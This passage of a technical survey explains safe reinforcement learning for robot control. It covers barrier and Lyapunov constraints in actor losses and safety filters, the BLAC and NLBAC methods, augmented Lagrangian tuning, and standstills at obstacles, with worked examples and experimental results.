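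where s is now the standard deviation of the five predictions and w the penalty on slack. The only change from the ordinary closed form is the term s²/w. With the reported w of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this term is 0.00001. The correction is then almost complete unless ‖a‖ is tiny, and it falls to half when ‖a‖ ≈ 0.003. The slack therefore mainly prevents huge corrections where the action has little effect on predicted safety. In principle it also weakens the filter where the networks disagree, the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' margin, although the pessimistic average works against this.

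The formula is differentiable and needs no solver. During training with proximal policy optimisation, an additional loss pulls the actor's average action towards the filtered one, much like the distance term in the policy view. The loss also keeps corrections small, which matters because the linear approximation is accurate only near the proposed action.

The researchers trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, on flat ground and tested it on flat and uneven terrain with noisy actions and sudden pushes. Their method had the highest success rates overall. The same learning algorithm with a one-step neural barrier function did worse, and the algorithm without a filter did much worse under noisy actions. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and the filter was often too cautious. But their list of settings gives a horizon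 of 5 steps, so it is unclear which horizon produced the main results.

Because the horizon is fixed, h also accounts only for failures within H steps. If a fall is already unavoidable but takes longer than that, the program labels the state as safe. Zhao and colleagues' discounted certificate has no fixed horizon, but the effect of a distant failure on its value becomes too small to distinguish from approximation error.

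The critic detected falls about 30 steps ahead on flat ground, compared with 12 for an existing fall predictor. But its predictions over the last five steps still rated 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground. A filter built on these predictions can prevent many falls, but it cannot correct an action that its critic wrongly rates as safe.

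## Putting barrier and Lyapunov constraints into the actor's loss

A designer can train the actor to meet the barrier and decrease conditions by adding a penalty for violations to its loss, instead of correcting its actions with a safety filter. The controller then solves no optimisation problem while it runs, and the conditions need not be linear in the action, but nothing checks an action before the system executes it. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues added both conditions to soft actor-critic in this way. They believe the result, the barrier-Lyapunov actor-critic (BLAC), was the first actor-critic method to impose the two as separate constraints.

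### One round of training

BLAC keeps the reward critics, temperature and replay buffer of soft actor-critic and adds a Lyapunov critic and a model of the system. Each round has six steps:

1. The actor draws an action, the system executes it, and the program stores the transition in the buffer.
2. The program takes a random batch of states x from the buffer, and the current actor draws a new action u for each.
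3. The model predicts each next state, x̂ = f(x) + g(x)u + d(x), where d is the average estimate of a Gaussian process.
4. The program computes how far each prediction falls short of the two conditions. The shortfalls are max(0, (1 − η)h(x) − h(x̂)) for the barrier condition and max(0, L(x̂) − (1 − β)L(x)) for the decrease condition.
5. It updates the critics, then the actor and the temperature.
6. It raises the weights on the shortfalls.

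The method needs a model to predict what follows the new action in step 2, because the buffer only records what followed the old action. Training uses the new action because it has to correct the current actor.

Suppose the vehicle is again at 8 m, with the wall at 10 m, the goal at 9.5 m and η = β = 0.1. After the step, h must be at least 1.8 and L at most 2.025. The batch contains this state four times, and the actor draws a different speed each time.

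| Speed drawn | Next h | Barrier shortfall | Next L | Decrease shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1.70 | 0.10 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.85 | 0 | 1.82 | 0 |
| 0.5 m/s | 1.95 | 0 | 2.10 | 0.08 |
| 0 m/s | 2.00 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.23 |

The average barrier shortfall B is 0.025, and the average decrease shortfall D is about 0.076. With one barrier function, the actor's loss is

average of [α log π(u | x) − Q(x, u)] + λB + ½ρB² + ζD + ½ρ′D²

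The first part is the ordinary soft actor-critic loss. The multipliers λ and ζ set the penalty per unit of shortfall, and the squared terms, weighted by ρ and ρ′, increase that penalty when the average shortfall is large. Each additional barrier function adds its own multiplier term and squared term. After updating the actor, the program adds a small multiple of B to λ and of D to ζ, and multiplies ρ and ρ′ by a constant greater than one.

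The gradient of a shortfall passes from h back through the predicted state and the action to the actor's weights. In the example, it lowers the 3 m/s proposal and raises the two slowest, while only the reward's gradient changes the 1.5 m/s proposal. A differentiable filter removes exactly this shortfall gradient.

Taking max(0, …) before averaging also prevents a state that easily meets the condition from offsetting another state's failure, by making its contribution zero. Han and colleagues' averaged condition allowed such offsetting.

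Zhao and colleagues tested BLAC on a simulated unicycle that had to reach a goal past obstacles and on the fourth of five cars in a line, with ten training runs per task. BLAC reached high rewards in fewer episodes and caused far fewer violations than Han and colleagues' method and three algorithms that limit expected total cost. None of these used barrier functions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from knowing h and a model. A more informative comparison is with a version of BLAC that lacks the decrease condition. In the car task, violations fell quickly to zero with both versions, but the full version earned more reward. This suggests that the barrier condition provided the safety, while the decrease condition sped up progress.

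### Setting the price of a violation

The simplest alternative is a fixed penalty in the reward, with a weight that the designer chooses. Suppose the vehicle's reward is highest at 3 m/s, with a loss of ½(v − 3)², and the limit is 2 m/s. A penalty of 0.5 for each m/s above the limit gives v = 2.5, which is still too fast. The smallest weight that works is 1, but to work this out the designer would need to know how much reward the vehicle gains from speeding.

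Dual ascent finds the weight automatically. It adds λ(v − 2) to the loss, and after each round it adds a step size times v − 2 to λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violation, which rises while the constraint fails and can fall once the policy is cautious enough. The augmented Lagrangian method also includes the squared term and usually uses ρ as the step size. The table shows the speed in the first four rounds, starting from λ = 0 and assuming the actor finds the exact best speed each round.

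| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dual ascent, step 0.1 | 3.0 | 2.90 | 2.81 | 2.73 |
| Dual ascent, step 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, ρ = 9 | 2.1 | 2.01 | 2.001 | 2.0001 |

Dual ascent permits speeding for many rounds if its step is small, and alternates between speeding and moving very slowly if the step is large. The squared term acts immediately, before λ has adjusted, and λ then removes the remaining error. With λ held at zero, the squared term would need ρ = 99 to bring the speed down to 2.01 m/s.

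The oscillation is worse in real training because the actor never finds the best action exactly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the multiplier lagging behind changes in the policy, which makes the penalty first too weak and then too strong.

One remedy treats updating the multiplier as a control problem and adds terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change, but these terms introduce gains that need tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), lowering one of these gains from 0.01 to 0.001 in a simulated car-pushing task raised the average cost from 35 to 121. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead lets the multiplier keep changing and gives its current value to the policy as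 an extra input.

Oscillation also limits the theoretical guarantees for dual ascent. Many cover only a mixture, a controller that picks one of all the policies from training at random. In the example, speeds of 1.10 and 2.81 m/s average 1.96 m/s, so the mixture respects the limit on average although one of its policies breaks it badly. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for the final policy instead. For a finite set of states and actions, the augmented Lagrangian method brings both the lost reward and the constraint violation below ε within a number of policy-gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 64.

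This result applies to limits on expected totals, not on every state, and it does not cover BLAC's neural networks. On standard simulated control tasks, Lu and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as established algorithms, including one that uses dual ascent, so the augmented Lagrangian is not better on every task.

### What remains to tune

BLAC's version differs from the textbook method in how it handles inequality constraints. According to *CSPO* (2026), the textbook squared term starts to act slightly before the limit, once the constraint is within λ/ρ of being violated. In the example, with λ = 1 and ρ = 9, this happens at 1.89 m/s. BLAC uses the max(0, …) form, which is zero everywhere within the limit. Zhao and colleagues take this form from *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Instantaneously Constrained Reinforcement Learning Problems*, by Li, Fridovich-Keil and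 colleagues. Since a shortfall is never negative, BLAC's multipliers can rise but never fall. This does no harm in the example, because every λ of at least 1 gives exactly 2 m/s. However, if a poorly trained actor drives λ up to 50 early on, λ stays at 50 or above for the rest of training.

Lu and colleagues warn that too large a penalty weight makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose λ = 1 and the program adjusts the speed by gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01. Once ρ exceeds 199, a step that starts just above the limit ends further below the limit than it started above it.

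In the successor to BLAC, the penalty weight grows by a constant factor every round and also serves as the multipliers' step size. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this removes one learning rate from the settings, but the weight is very sensitive to the growth factor. Over 10,000 rounds, a factor of 1.0001 multiplies the weight by 2.7, while 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. According to *CSPO*, sharing one parameter can make the multipliers grow aggressively and oscillate in deep reinforcement learning, and often requires tuning for each task. Zhang and colleagues limit the risk by capping the weight and raising it only while violations remain too large.

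### What an average hides

Suppose h is measured in metres, and 255 states in a batch of 256 meet the barrier condition while one misses it by 0.3 m. The average shortfall is 0.3/256 ≈ 0.0012 m, the same as if all 256 states missed the condition by 1.2 mm each. A 1.2 mm miss is harmless in almost every state. The single 0.3 m miss might be a vehicle that starts 0.22 m from a wall and must stay at least 0.20 m away, but that the actor drives 0.10 m past the wall.

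The squared term does not distinguish these cases, because BLAC squares the average shortfall rather than each individual shortfall. In the gradient of the loss, every failing state gets the same weight, (λ + ρB)/256, however badly it fails. With λ = 1 and ρ = 100, the numerator is 1.12. If BLAC squared each shortfall before averaging, the numerator for the bad state would be 1 + 100 × 0.3 = 31.

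The 2025 successor sums the shortfalls over the batch instead of averaging them. A single failure therefore carries much more weight against the reward, which remains an average. But the sum is 0.3 in both cases, so it still does not distinguish one crash from 256 trivial failures.

A failure can also be missing from the batch. If one stored state in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 2.5% of batches of 256 contain one, and the rest may show no shortfall. No batch contains states that the system has never visited.

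Shortfalls are never negative, so if their average were exactly zero, the condition would hold under the model at almost every state and action that the program can sample. Training only makes the average small, so a low training loss does not establish forward invariance.

Written formulas can easily omit the step of taking max(0, …) at each state. In *Stable and Safe Human-aligned Reinforcement Learning through Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2024) write the constraint as a plain average that must not be positive. If one state fails by 0.3 and the other 255 pass with 0.01 to spare, the average is about −0.009, so the batch passes. Their code, however, sets negative values to zero at each sampled state before averaging, so states that pass can't offset one that fails.

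### A separate price for each state

A single multiplier also weights violations equally in every state. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes a policy too cautious in safe regions and leaves it unsafe in hazardous ones. They replace the multiplier with a network λ(x) that gives each state its own weight, and they square each state's violation separately. Their violation measure F(x) is the expected discounted number of future steps in violation, starting from x.

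Multiplier networks were unstable in earlier work because raising the price at one state also changes it at others. The network may penalise safe states near an obstacle, or forget a hazard that the current policy no longer visits. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a target price for each state in the batch,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

and train the network to match it, as in ordinary regression. They update the prices less often than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond. They report better safety and return than existing methods in their experiments.

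Their proof that the Lagrange multipliers converge and the resulting policy is optimal assumes that F is convex in the policy. Obstacle avoidance breaks this assumption. One policy that steers left around a pillar and another that steers right may both satisfy the constraints, but a policy that averages their actions drives into the pillar. The proof also assumes that each round finds the exact best policy and that the networks represent every function exactly. It therefore supports the scheme but does not certify a controller trained with it.

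### Exploration noise

BLAC computes the shortfalls for randomly drawn actions, so an actor can fail the condition even if its average action meets it. At 8 m, the barrier condition allows 2 m/s. Suppose the actor's speed is roughly normal, with a mean of 1.8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. The mean is within the limit, but about 25% of the draws exceed it, and the average shortfall is 4.5 mm. With the same standard deviation, the actor would have to lower its mean speed to about 1.07 m/s to reduce such draws to one in a thousand.

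At this distance, a sampled speed slightly above the limit violates the barrier condition but doesn't cause a collision. Closer to the wall, the same noise can cause one. If the vehicle is 5 cm from the wall and the actor's mean speed is zero, a sampled speed above 0.5 m/s drives it into the wall within one step. This happens in about 5% of steps.

The actor can reduce the shortfall by staying farther from the unsafe region or by making its actions less random, but the entropy temperature counteracts the second option. As long as some sampled actions violate a constraint, the average shortfall stays above zero and the multipliers keep rising, so the actor should become more cautious the longer it trains.

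Switching the noise off after training helps. If the condition is linear in the action and the average shortfall over all draws at a state is zero, the mean action also meets the condition there. This does not help during training, when the system executes the random draws.

### Replacing the nominal model

BLAC needs a control-affine nominal model, and Zhao and colleagues tested it only with barrier functions of relative degree one. Its Gaussian process slows down as data accumulate, so they stopped updating it after a certain number of episodes. BLAC's 2025 successor, NLBAC, replaces both the nominal model and the Gaussian process with a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that outputs the state's rate of change, dx/dt. A numerical solver integrates this output over one time step to predict the next state, so the same network works with different step lengths.

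The program trains this network on short recorded sequences of states and actions by reducing the average prediction error. If the designer knows the system is control-affine, two networks can represent f and g separately. Zhao and colleagues used this structure for the unicycle and the planar quadcopter but assumed nothing about the form of the cars' dynamics.

NLBAC predicts as many steps ahead as the relative degree, from one for the unicycle to three for the planar quadcopter, with the current actor choosing each action. The values of h at the predicted states go into the discrete-time chain for higher relative degrees, and any shortfall goes into the actor's loss as before. When NLBAC learns its barrier certificate instead of using a given h, one step is enough.

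Even three steps of 0.02 s cover only 0.06 s, so prediction errors have little time to build up. They accumulate more in some other model-based methods, which train their critics on long imagined trajectories. Because the horizon is short, NLBAC relies on h to account for anything further ahead, such as a long braking distance.

### Results on four simulated tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared NLBAC with six other algorithms on the unicycle, the cars, the planar quadcopter and a quadrotor in a physics simulator. The most relevant competitor is SAC-RCBF, the differentiable safety filter of Emam and colleagues, which also uses barrier functions and a model. They trained each algorithm ten times per task for 200 episodes, except on the quadrotor, where they trained it five times for 1,100 episodes. The table gives the average total reward and safety cost per episode over the last 50 episodes.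 The last column shows whichever of the other five algorithms earned the most reward.

| Task | NLBAC: reward / cost | SAC-RCBF: reward / cost | Best of the others: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 692.6 / 0.00 | 489.8 / 0.00 | 221.1 / 4.99 |
| Car following | 185.3 / 0.00 | 155.3 / 0.00 | 38.2 / 137.5 |
| Planar quadcopter (take-off and landing) | 1,498.5 / 0.66 | 82.3 / 4.54 | −27.1 / 6,310 |
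| Quadrotor (learned certificate) | 259.3 / 0.09 | not run | 239.7 / 204.9 |

NLBAC earned the most reward on every task, but the size of its lead depends heavily on goal bonuses that the researchers set, so success rates would have been easier to interpret. Reaching the goal earned the planar quadcopter 1,500 points and the unicycle 500. NLBAC scored 1,498.5 on the quadcopter, which suggests that it reached the goal in nearly every late episode. It led SAC-RCBF's filtered controller by 1,416 points on that task, as would happen if that controller missed the bonus about 94% of the time and otherwise did equally well. The same calculation for the unicycle gives a miss rate of 41%.

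SAC-RCBF has no Lyapunov decrease condition, so these results do not separate the effect of that condition from the effect of using a loss instead of a filter. Its nominal model was also imperfect, although a Gaussian process corrected it.

Small safety costs remained on two tasks at the end of training. An average cost of 0.66 could come from minor violations in many episodes or serious ones in a few. The table also does not show that the filter was safer earlier in training. In the 2024 car-following experiment, Zhao and colleagues found no violations with SAC-RCBF throughout training, while their own method caused violations at first and later came close to zero. This difference matters most if the system has to learn on real hardware.

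The comparison with the other five algorithms is less informative. Four of them limit an expected total cost, and three of those learn only from fresh data, so 200 episodes gives them little to learn from. The researchers also made the state spaces large, so a poorly trained controller could drift far and accumulate very large costs. On the planar quadcopter, one algorithm's average cost was 939,416. Costs that high show that a controller never learned the task, but they are little evidence of how well its constraint method works. More generally, the researchers adapted the tasks, designed the rewards and ran the baselines themselves.

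Training NLBAC took much less time than training SAC-RCBF for the same number of episodes:

| Task | NLBAC | SAC-RCBF |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 2 h 3 min | 9 h 43 min |
| Car following | 2 h 43 min | 5 h 30 min |
| Planar quadcopter | 2 h 52 min | 26 h 53 min |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because SAC-RCBF has to differentiate through the filter's quadratic program. The three algorithms that learn only from fresh data took 6 to 22 minutes on these tasks but performed far worse.

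After training, the researchers tested the controllers on the unicycle and the planar quadcopter in conditions absent from training. They simulated a slope and a side wind of increasing strength, and scaled the unicycle's speed and the quadcopter's turning rate by factors from 0.6 to 1.5. NLBAC and SAC-RCBF both kept safety costs at or near zero. Plain soft actor-critic still earned high rewards but violated the safety limits. NLBAC's reward on the unicycle fell noticeably when the speed scaling changed. These tests covered one kind of disturbance at a time, in simulators where the controllers had otherwise learned the task well.

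### Testing the augmented Lagrangian separately

To test the training method, Zhao and colleagues replaced the augmented Lagrangian in NLBAC with dual ascent and left the other settings unchanged. They tried five fixed learning rates for the multipliers on the unicycle, linearly decaying rates on the cars and exponentially decaying rates on the planar quadcopter, with fifteen runs per setting. Dual ascent caused many more violations than the augmented Lagrangian, which had the fewest for most of training and eventually reached high rewards.

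This is the most direct evidence for the method, because both versions had the same barrier functions, Lyapunov critic and type of model. It does not show that dual ascent must fail, since the other settings may have suited the augmented Lagrangian better, and the researchers note that more careful tuning might help. The experiment also introduced the squared term together with a penalty weight that grows throughout training, so it cannot separate their effects. Running dual ascent with a multiplier step that grows at the same rate would show how much of the improvement comes from the squared term.

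## When safety and stability cannot both be satisfied

Sometimes no action meets both the barrier condition and the decrease condition. Suppose the vehicle is again at 8 m with the wall at 10 m, but the goal moves from 9.5 m to 12 m, behind the wall. With η = β = 0.1, the barrier condition still limits the speed to 2 m/s. The decrease condition requires L to fall from 16 to at most 14.4 in one step, which takes a speed of at least 2.05 m/s.

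A slightly smaller β would close this gap at 8 m, but the gap widens as the vehicle approaches the wall. At 9 m the limit is 1 m/s and the requirement is 1.54 m/s. At the wall the limit is zero and the requirement is 1.03 m/s. No choice of η and β helps there, because any movement towards the goal causes a collision.

An actor trained on penalties trades safety against stability according to the current multipliers, with no priority for safety. Just above 2 m/s, extra speed increases the barrier shortfall by 0.1 per m/s and reduces the decrease shortfall by about 0.76 per m/s. Ignoring the reward and the squared terms, the actor therefore breaks the barrier condition once ζ, the multiplier on the decrease condition, exceeds about 0.13λ, where λ is the multiplier on the barrier condition. The violation raises λ until the actor slows down, and slowing down raises ζ. At least one shortfall is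 always positive, so the multipliers never settle. At the wall, the threshold is about 0.25λ, and the actor drives into the wall if ζ exceeds it.

Zhao and colleagues exclude tasks where no safe path leads to the goal, but safety and stability can still conflict in the tasks they keep. In car following, the fourth car should stay 9 to 10 m behind the third, but the fifth car reacts only to the third, so keeping the desired gap can bring the fourth car too close to the fifth. In the unicycle task, safety and stability conflict when an obstacle stands between the robot and its goal.

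### A standstill in front of an obstacle

In this example, a controller sets a robot's velocity directly. The robot is at (−1, 0), touching an obstacle of radius 1 m centred at the origin, and its goal is at (3, 0). The actor outputs a velocity of (4, 0) m/s, straight towards the goal. Since h = 0, the barrier condition rules out any movement towards the obstacle, so the filter adds (−4, 0) and the robot stands still. The state is the same at the next step, so the robot remains where it is.

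A safe detour of 4.74 m reaches the goal, compared with 4 m for the direct path. But at (−1, 0), no safe action reduces the straight-line distance to the goal, because moving forward causes a collision and moving sideways or back increases the distance. The decrease condition and the barrier condition therefore cannot both hold at this point.

How much this matters depends on what happens nearby. Let the actor propose a forward speed of k₁ times the remaining forward distance and a sideways speed of k₂ times the sideways offset, towards the axis through the goal. If the robot touches the obstacle at a small angle φ from that axis, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle. The robot slides along the edge, with

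dφ/dt ≈ (4k₁ − k₂) φ

With k₁ = k₂ = 1 per second, the robot's angle from the axis grows. A robot that touches the obstacle 1° off the axis slides a quarter of the way round it in about 1.6 s and continues to the goal. Only a robot that arrives exactly on the axis gets stuck, and a little noise frees it. With k₂ = 5, the angle shrinks, and every robot that touches the obstacle within 41° of the axis gets stuck. Without the obstacle, both controllers bring the robot to the goal from any starting point.

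### When a standstill attracts

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, analysed the quadratic program of Ames and colleagues, which enforces the barrier condition strictly and the decrease condition with slack. For a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, a standstill on the boundary can occur only where the gradients of L and h line up, so that ∇L = s∇h for some s ≥ 0. Their second theorem shows that such a point attracts nearby trajectories if

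H_L − s H_h is positive definite

where H_L and H_h are the matrices of second derivatives of L and h. The proof shows that only directions along the boundary matter, because the barrier condition already pulls the state towards the boundary from either side.

Geometrically, the condition means that L has a local minimum at that point among the safe states. Every small safe movement then raises L, so a controller designed to lower L stays where it is. In the robot example, let L weight the squared forward and sideways distances by w₁ and w₂. The standstill attracts robots if w₂ > 4w₁, the same threshold as for k₁ and k₂. If L is the squared distance itself, the weights are equal, so the standstill repels robots to either side.

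Reis and colleagues simulated an obstacle of radius 1.5 centred 3 units from the goal, with a sideways weight six times the forward weight. In this layout, the standstill attracts when that ratio exceeds three. A robot that started at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, ended up stuck behind it.

Whether the standstill attracts depends on the obstacle's shape as well as on L. For a flat wall across the robot's path, H_h is zero along the wall, so the standstill attracts under any quadratic L. This is consistent with the behaviour of Du and colleagues' quadrotor, which often got stuck in front of a wall. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) characterises where standstills can occur for general control-affine systems and proposes a modified quadratic program.

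### The price of slack

Adding slack to the Lyapunov decrease condition lets the program return an action whenever the barrier condition alone has a solution. The proof of forward invariance still holds because the barrier condition is met at every moment, but the proof of convergence no longer applies. When the goal is behind the wall, this is the right compromise because the vehicle slows down and stays on the safe side. In front of the obstacle, however, the robot stays stuck even though a path exists.

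Slack can also prevent convergence where there is no obstacle at all. Take a system that drifts away from its goal, dx/dt = x + u, with L = ½x² and a required rate of decrease of 1. The program analysed by Reis and colleagues minimises u² + pδ², where δ is the slack. Close to the goal, the slack needed is so small that accepting it costs less than acting. The solution is

u = −1.5 x³ / (x² + 1/p)

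which is too weak near x = 0 to stop the drift. The system settles at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal, or 0.14 for p = 100. A larger penalty reduces the distance but never removes it. A filter around a controller that already stabilises the system avoids this problem, since it changes nothing near a goal in the interior of the safe set.

To remove standstills on the boundary, Reis and colleagues let L rotate about the goal while the robot moves. A third constraint turns L so that its gradient cannot line up with the gradient of h near the boundary. L must not be round, since rotating a round function does not change it. For a convex obstacle and a full-rank g(x), they prove that the safe set stays forward invariant and that no standstill remains on its boundary. In their simulations, the trajectories that had ended behind the obstacle now reached the goal, including those of two nonlinear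 systems. The theorem does not prove that every trajectory reaches the goal.

### Backup controllers

BLAC keeps the conflict out of the actor's hands by switching to a second controller. This backup solves a quadratic program for m, the difference between a nominal action and the action it executes:

minimise ½ mᵀQm − κ ∇L·g(x) m + k ε²

subject to h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(state) − ε

Here Q weights the size of the change, and κ and k are further weights. The first term keeps the action near the nominal one, and the second favours changes that lower L. This time the slack ε relaxes the barrier condition, so the program always has a solution, but strict forward invariance is lost. If the predictions are exact, the weaker bound of −ε/η from Cheng and colleagues' filter still applies.

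If L is the straight-line distance, the second term cannot end the standstill in the example, because the gradient of L has no sideways component. The nominal action has to end it instead. For the unicycle, Zhao and colleagues set the nominal action to the largest permitted action, which includes turning, so the robot explores while the constraint keeps it away from the obstacle. For the car, they set it to zero, and the barrier conditions supply whatever speed safety requires.

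The switching rules depend on the task. The unicycle's backup takes over when the robot gets trapped near an obstacle, and the actor resumes once the robot is far enough away or a time limit expires. The car's backup takes over when the fourth car is too close to the fifth and returns control once it leaves the danger area. These rules respond to the consequences of a conflict and do not test whether a suitable action exists, so the unicycle loses time before the switch and the car may already have broken its limit.

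BLAC includes no proof that the switching ends. In the example with k₂ = 5, if the backup releases the robot 30° from the axis, the robot returns directly to the standstill. The backup has to carry it past 41° to prevent this, but a rule based on distance or time doesn't account for that angle. A designer can usually avoid the loop by choosing a generous distance, but this makes the detours longer.

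In NLBAC, Zhao and colleagues replace the quadratic program by a second learned actor. It trains on the barrier condition without the decrease condition, and its objective is

maximise V(next state)

where V is the value function of the main actor. The objective thus assumes one backup step followed by a return to the main actor, although the switching rule can leave the backup in charge for many steps. A learned backup can handle non-convex constraints, which the quadratic program cannot do directly. Its designer can also raise the minimum randomness of its actions so that it tries more ways out. Random actions work well where the standstill repels, but where it attracts, they have to carry the robot out of the whole trapped region. As with the main actor, the barrier condition enters only through a loss, so the learned backup has no proof of invariance at all.

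The published pseudocode of both methods stores a transition only when the main actor chose the action, so the backup's successful escapes never enter the replay buffer and the main actor has to discover the detour itself. The BLAC experiments include no version without the backup, so they do not show how much the backup contributed to the results.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the backup may be unnecessary when NLBAC learns its barrier certificate H. They prove that a system starting from a state the policy can keep safe eventually stops visiting infeasible states, where any progress towards the goal immediately violates safety. The proof assumes that in every infeasible state, each updated policy has some chance of obeying the decrease condition and therefore of violating safety. H is then negative in these states, and the barrier constraint keeps the system away from them.

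This assumption is hard to accept. A policy that stops in front of the obstacle never crashes, so H is zero there and does not steer the system away. The theorem on growing safe sets also assumes the opposite, that each new policy meets the barrier constraint wherever some policy can. The result describes a plausible way of learning, in which crashes near an obstacle teach the policy to keep its distance, but it does not protect against a policy that has learned to wait in front of the obstacle.

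### Tuning the controller together with its filter

In the example, k₁ and k₂ determine whether the standstill attracts, so training the controller with the filter in place may prevent the trap. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, do this for linear systems with a linear nominal controller u = −Kx. They jointly tune the gain K, the matrix that weights corrections in different directions, and the rate in the barrier condition. The objective is the average squared distance from the goal over simulated runs, plus a term for the distance at the end, so a run that gets stuck is heavily penalized.

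Changing K to help around obstacles could make the controller unstable elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore require at every update that some quadratic function xᵀPx decreases under the nominal controller. They rewrite this requirement as inequalities on determinants and solve a small optimisation problem at each update to keep them all satisfied. If the starting controller is stabilising and the steps are small enough, every later controller is stabilising too, even if the simulated gradients are inaccurate. The filter separately keeps the safe set forward invariant, provided its own optimisation problem always has a suitable solution.

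Neither guarantee covers convergence of the filtered system from every safe state. The evidence for that comes from simulations of a point whose velocity the controller sets:

- Inside a disc, the initial controller had two standstills on the edge, one of them attracting. After training, none appeared.
- With one circular obstacle, the initial standstill attracted some of the trajectories. After training, all the simulated trajectories reached the goal.
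- With five elliptical obstacles in a box, there were three attracting standstills and one repelling one. After training, only repelling ones remained, and all sampled starts led to the goal.

Chen and colleagues point out that a linear controller with a filter leaves, at best, one point per circular obstacle where the robot comes to a standstill. The robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and a continuous controller must leave a dividing line of starting points from which it does neither. Training can make nearby trajectories move away from that line but cannot remove it.

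For the task with several obstacles, they merged all the barrier functions into one smooth function to keep the filter's closed form. The merged function is never larger than the smallest of the originals, so it remains safe but excludes some safe states. With their settings, it is 0.14 lower than that smallest value at a point equally close to two obstacles and far from the rest. They leave nonlinear systems and controllers to future work, so the guarantee on the nominal controller does not yet apply to the neural actors of BLAC and NLBAC.

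### A decrease target within the actuators' reach

The decrease condition can also conflict with the actuators, without any obstacle. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic*, address this case, and their experiments use no barrier function. Their L is the quadratic from the Riccati equation, computed for a linear model of the tracking error that they fitted to 24 recorded episodes per task. They replace the fixed target for the next value of L by

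max{ (1 − β) L, L* + a small slack }

where L* is the lowest value that the model predicts for any action within the limits. The actor's loss penalises only the excess over this target.

Suppose the vehicle is at 8 m, its goal is at 12 m, there is no wall, and its top speed is 1 m/s. The plain target is 14.4, but the lowest value the vehicle can reach is L* = 3.9² = 15.21. With the paper's slack, the new target is about 15.23, which requires a speed of at least 0.98 m/s. For the quadrotors, solving a quadratic program with at most four variables gives L* exactly.

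They prove that some permitted action always meets the target, so a large enough network can make the penalty as small as desired. Meeting the target does not guarantee that L falls, however. For the pendulum at rest 40° from upright with a weak motor, L rises under every permitted torque, and the target is the smallest possible rise. The idea would not get a stationary robot moving either. If the program computed L* over only the actions that also meet the barrier condition, the best action at (−1, 0) would be to stay put, and the robot would incur no penalty for doing so.

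The main experiment tested whether one setting of the method works under different actuator limits. In simulation, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane (2D) had to fly a circle, and a full quadrotor (3D) had to fly a tilted ellipse. Kushwaha and Biron scaled the range of the actor's commands by factors from 0.35 to 2 and retrained every learner for 24,000 steps at each scale. One baseline was an action prior, which pulls the actor towards the action of a regulator computed from the same linear model. The table gives the average return, out of a maximum of 250.

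| Task | Limits scaled by | Attainable target | Soft actor-critic | Action prior, fixed weight | Action prior, retuned | Plain target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | 2 | 195 | 169 | 129 | 188 | 178 |
| 2D | 1 | 186 | 132 | 176 | 176 | 166 |
| 2D | 0.5 | 148 | 106 | 127 | 128 | 72 |
| 3D | 2 | 189 | 87 | 196 | 192 | 180 |
| 3D | 1 | 189 | 82 | 195 | 195 | 188 |
| 3D | 0.5 | 171 | 79 | 167 | 167 | 177 |
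| 3D | 0.35 | 150 | 76 | 112 | 108 | 156 |

Agents scored significantly higher with the attainable target than with plain soft actor-critic in all seven combinations of task and limits, by 26 to 107 points. Under the tightest limits, plain soft actor-critic failed in 82% of 2D test episodes and 88% of 3D ones, against 1% and 20% with the attainable target. Plain soft actor-critic was still improving when training stopped, so the gap may shrink with longer training.

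The action prior outperformed the attainable target by 6.4 points in 3D under the original limits (95% interval 2.3 to 10.6). Its average was also higher in 3D under the widest limits. Under the tightest limits, it scored 20 points lower in 2D and 42 points lower in 3D, even after retuning. A designer who knows the limits in advance may do as well or better with a tuned prior, but the attainable target is the safer choice if the limits may change.

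The comparison with the plain target is the most direct test of infeasibility, and its results are mixed. Under the tightest limits, the plain target was out of reach in 80% of the states visited in 2D, and making it attainable roughly doubled the return. In 3D it was out of reach in half the states, yet it did no worse than the attainable target. An unattainable target can therefore substantially harm training, but how often it is unattainable does not predict the damage. At the original limits, a target based on what the regulator would achieve worked about as well as one based on the best possible action, so it seems to matter more that a target is attainable than that it is optimal.

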